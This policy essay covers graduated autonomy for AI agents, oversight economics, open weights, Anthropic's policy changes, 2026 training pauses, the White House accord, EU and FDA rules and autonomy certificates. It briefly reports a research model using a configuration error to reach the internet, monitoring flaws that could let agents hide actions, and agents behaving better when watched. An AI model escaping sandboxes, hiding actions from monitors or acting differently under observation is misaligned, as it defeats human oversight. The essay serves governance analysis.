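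A developer can grant an agent autonomy for one kind of action at a time, as a middle course between withholding it and releasing it freely. Karnofsky suggested an early version of this in 2012, in which people would drop steps of review as a tool proved reliable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying the same standards to very different agents creates either needless barriers or dangerous gaps in oversight. They would also consider the complexity of an agent's goals and the range of domains in which it can work. A robotaxi, for instance, drives without a person at the wheel but can do almost nothing else, which makes it much easier to test than a general assistant.

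The amount of freedom can then depend on the domain, on whether people can undo the action, and on the agent's record. An email assistant might start like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | At first | After a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a newsletter | Yes | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Reply to a regular contact | Only before the message leaves | Writes a draft for approval | Sends after a ten-minute delay |
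| Pay a new supplier | Rarely | Prepares the payment for approval | Still needs approval |

A simple calculation explains why the last row doesn't change. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability *p* and then costs *L*, a reviewer catches a share *q* of the errors, and each review costs *r*. Review is worth its cost if

*qpL* > *r*

If a 30-second review costs 25 cents, reviewing a filing decision that someone can reverse for 10 cents is never worthwhile. But if a mistaken payment would permanently lose $5,000, and the reviewer catches every mistake, review is worthwhile unless the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 20,000 payments. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, a company would need about 60,000 payments in a row without a mistake. At 50 payments a day, that would take more than three years.

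A good record can therefore justify autonomy much sooner for common actions with little at stake than for rare ones with a lot at stake. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, review stops being worthwhile once mistakes fall to about one in 2,700 payments. But a weak reviewer doesn't make the payments any safer, so the company would do better to cap them, or to hold them for a day so that someone could cancel a bad one.

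An agent's record also shows only how it behaves in conditions like those it has already faced. Ten thousand correct replies to colleagues are little evidence of how an assistant will respond to a skilled attacker. An agent might also behave better while someone reviews its actions than when no one does, so a developer should keep checking a random sample of actions after removing the approval step.

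An agent's track record can become misleading when the agent gets a new model, a new tool or a large addition to its notes, even if the product keeps its name. After such a change, an assistant that had been approved to send messages should go back to only drafting them, at least until it passes the earlier tests again.

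## Who sets the limits, and can they be kept in place?

The model's developer, the maker of the harness, the organisation that deploys the agent and the user each control some of the agent's limits. When an email assistant gets a new model, for example, it won't go back to drafting unless somebody changes the setting, and somebody else may be able to change it back.

| Who | What they can tighten or lift | What they can't control |
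|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, access to the model, monitoring of its own service | What another company's harness does with the model's output |
| Harness maker | The loop, the available tools, default permissions, the sandbox | Changes that users make to an open-source harness |
| Deploying organisation | Credentials, network access, rules for its staff | The model's training |
| User | Approval settings, connected accounts, the request | Limits that the organisation enforces |

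One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, makes both Claude and Claude Code.

An action happens only if the model requests it, the harness runs it, the organisation's systems accept it and the user's settings allow it. If *M*, *H*, *O* and *U* are the sets of actions that each of these lets through, the agent can perform only the actions in

*M* ∩ *H* ∩ *O* ∩ *U*

Anyone in the table can therefore tighten a limit alone, but lifting one limit has no effect on an action that another still blocks. (*M* is less definite than the others, because training makes some requests rare but not impossible.)

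### Open weights and open harnesses

This protection is weaker when one person controls several of the sets. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own or rented computers. A person who runs one in an open-source harness such as OpenClaw controls *M*, *H* and *U*. They can delete the approval step from the harness and train the model to refuse less. They can therefore build the same kind of agent as a commercial product without its restrictions.

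They still don't control *O* for anyone else's systems. A bank can require a second confirmation for large payments whichever model fills in the form, and a company can block unknown programs from its network.

An open harness with a closed model is an intermediate case. The user can remove the approval step, but the developer still runs the model, so it can monitor requests and close the user's account. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either once people have downloaded the weights. If it later releases a version with better safety training, only the people who want that version will install it.

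Open models are also not far behind closed ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gives a rough idea of the lag, although it compares countries rather than open and closed models.

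If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, open models that are six months behind the leading models can complete tasks about a third as long, and those twelve months behind can complete tasks about a tenth as long. Restrictions on closed models can therefore delay when people who want to misuse an ability get it, but probably not by much more than a year. The restrictions have a more lasting effect on ordinary users, many of whom never change the default settings.

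### Why it is hard to hold back alone

Suppose a safeguard prevents expected harm worth *H*, of which the company would have to pay a share *s*, and costs the company business worth *C*. On purely financial grounds, the company will keep the safeguard only if

*sH* > *C*

If a safeguard prevents $10 million in harm and the company would have paid a tenth of that, the safeguard is worth $1 million to the company. Keeping it might lose the company $3 million if customers can move to a rival with fewer restrictions, but only $500,000 if every rival has the same safeguard. Each company might therefore drop a safeguard that it would keep if its rivals did too.

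Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

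Anthropic (2026) also says in its announcement of the new version that the thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't establish that they were dangerous, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

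The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause applied only to an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. So Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if others did not keep up, whereas now it starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead, though it has kept the safeguards it already had.

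The new policy also changed a threshold that concerns autonomy. Previously, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that this was becoming harder to say with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to making a written case, though its new risk reports may include some of the same material.

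Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. These are good points, but the change weakens the warning that Anthropic can give governments. A pause under the old pledge would have been credible because it required a sacrifice from the company. Governments can much more easily ignore a report of unacceptable risk if the company carries on anyway.

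### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused in 2026, although no pledge required them to. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

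Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to make the weights harder to steal and improve the model's alignment. The company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps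 News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Neither pause in training restricted the agents that people were already using. The pauses are also hard to check from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. It adds that the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. That is some reason to believe the delay is real, though only Anthropic can decide when it has done enough to end it.

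Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a more advanced model, during which it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. The model can still do safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

He also proposes mandatory risk assessments and independent tests. Regulators could then block a company from releasing a model, training it or using it internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Rules that apply to every competitor would reduce *C*, since customers couldn't avoid a safeguard by switching companies.

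A US law would have less effect on competition from China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks that good choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe, which six weeks of extra work won't resolve.

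### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The controls should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

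The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore comply while their auditors check different things.

In December the White House and the companies set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the White House has announced no penalty for missing them.

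Existing law may give such promises some force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, but that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have could therefore face legal trouble even if no law requires the safeguard. This also gives companies a reason to make vague promises.

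### Does anyone reward restraint?

Competition doesn't always favour fewer restrictions. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice, and he has sometimes seen the same with customers. thezvi quotes this account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job.

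Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after its delay was announced, Nolan reports. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were joining a major index, so index funds had to buy them that day. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors value safety.

ExxonMobil runs its two systems with less autonomy than their capability would allow. This is better evidence because the company would bear much of the losses from a mistake, which means its *s* in the formula is high. Insurers could have a similar effect if they charged less for agents that need approval to make irreversible payments, but they would first need to know how often agents cause losses with and without approval.

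### What EU law says about oversight and learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules on autonomy and learning for high-risk systems. These include many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, but not a typical coding agent. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

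Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent that sorts job applications could work alone for hours if a trained person can follow what it does and stop it.

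Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, with biased outputs "influencing input for future operations". Suppose, for example, that the hiring agent rejects several applicants from one university and saves a note that the university produces weak candidates. The next month it reads the note as evidence and rejects more applicants from that university.

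A system also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, Article 43 exempts changes "pre-determined by the provider" and described in the technical documentation. The developer of the hiring agent could plan for it to learn which interview times managers prefer, but a new rule about whom to reject could require another assessment.

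Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. An employer may therefore become legally responsible for the whole system if it adds a tool for rejecting applicants to an agent that previously only ranked them.

It is less clear how the rules apply to external memory. The Act's introductory text describes adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a system change while in use. An agent that keeps notes seems to fit that description even though its weights are frozen, but the Act doesn't mention notes files.

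### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

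For example, a company that sells software for finding strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans and raise no more false alarms than the current version. The company could then release a version that passed, but it would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for tumours too. A plan can also cover automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals.

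A similar plan could work for an email assistant, with rules for what it may save, which safety tests it must pass after an update, and when the developer must restore the previous notes or weights. But the plan would be harder to write, because an assistant does thousands of different tasks and few have a clear measure of success like the share of strokes found. The FDA can also keep an unauthorised device off the market, but no agency has the same power over general agents.

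Official guidance for agents is mostly voluntary. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit what agents can access, decide where people must approve actions, and make particular people accountable. In February, NIST began a US initiative on standards for agents, including standards for their security and identity. Reliable identification would help a bank or website decide which agents to accept. However, neither the framework nor the initiative can make a private user keep an approval step.

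### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and propose certificates that would give the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and other developers and agents could read it.

An independent body, such as a government institute, a non-profit like METR or a private company, would issue the certificate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests, then certify the agent or ask for changes.

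It is much easier to prove that an agent stays below a given level of autonomy if the harness enforces the limit. A tester can read the code and confirm that every payment waits for approval. If the agent asks for approval only because it was trained to, the tester has to try many situations and could still miss a rare failure.

The certificate also couldn't show that supervision works. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. An email assistant could be certified at level 4 even if its user approves every request without reading it.

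Changes to the model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, which the developer would then have to renew. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor changes. Their examples of what a certificate covers don't include memory, though a new note in memory can matter as much as a new instruction.

| Change | Would the certificate survive? |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | No, the developer would have to renew it |
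| The developer adds a payment tool | No, though a narrow tool may need only a short review |
| The agent saves a note | Unclear, since the proposal doesn't cover memory directly |
| The user turns off approvals | Only if the issuer had tested the agent without them |

Renewing a certificate after every change would be impractical for an agent that updates its weights or notes several times a day. The certificate could instead include a plan like the FDA's, listing the permitted changes and the tests that the agent must keep passing. It would remain valid if the agent saved a note about meeting times, but would lapse if the agent rewrote its own payment tool.

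Open-source agents are harder to certify, because a user can copy the certificate, delete the approval step and present the agent as unchanged. A company that runs an agent on its own servers could sign each request to confirm that the certified version sent it. A bank could then refuse payments from agents without a valid signature. This wouldn't stop anyone from running an unrestricted agent at home, but it would limit what that agent could do on other people's systems.
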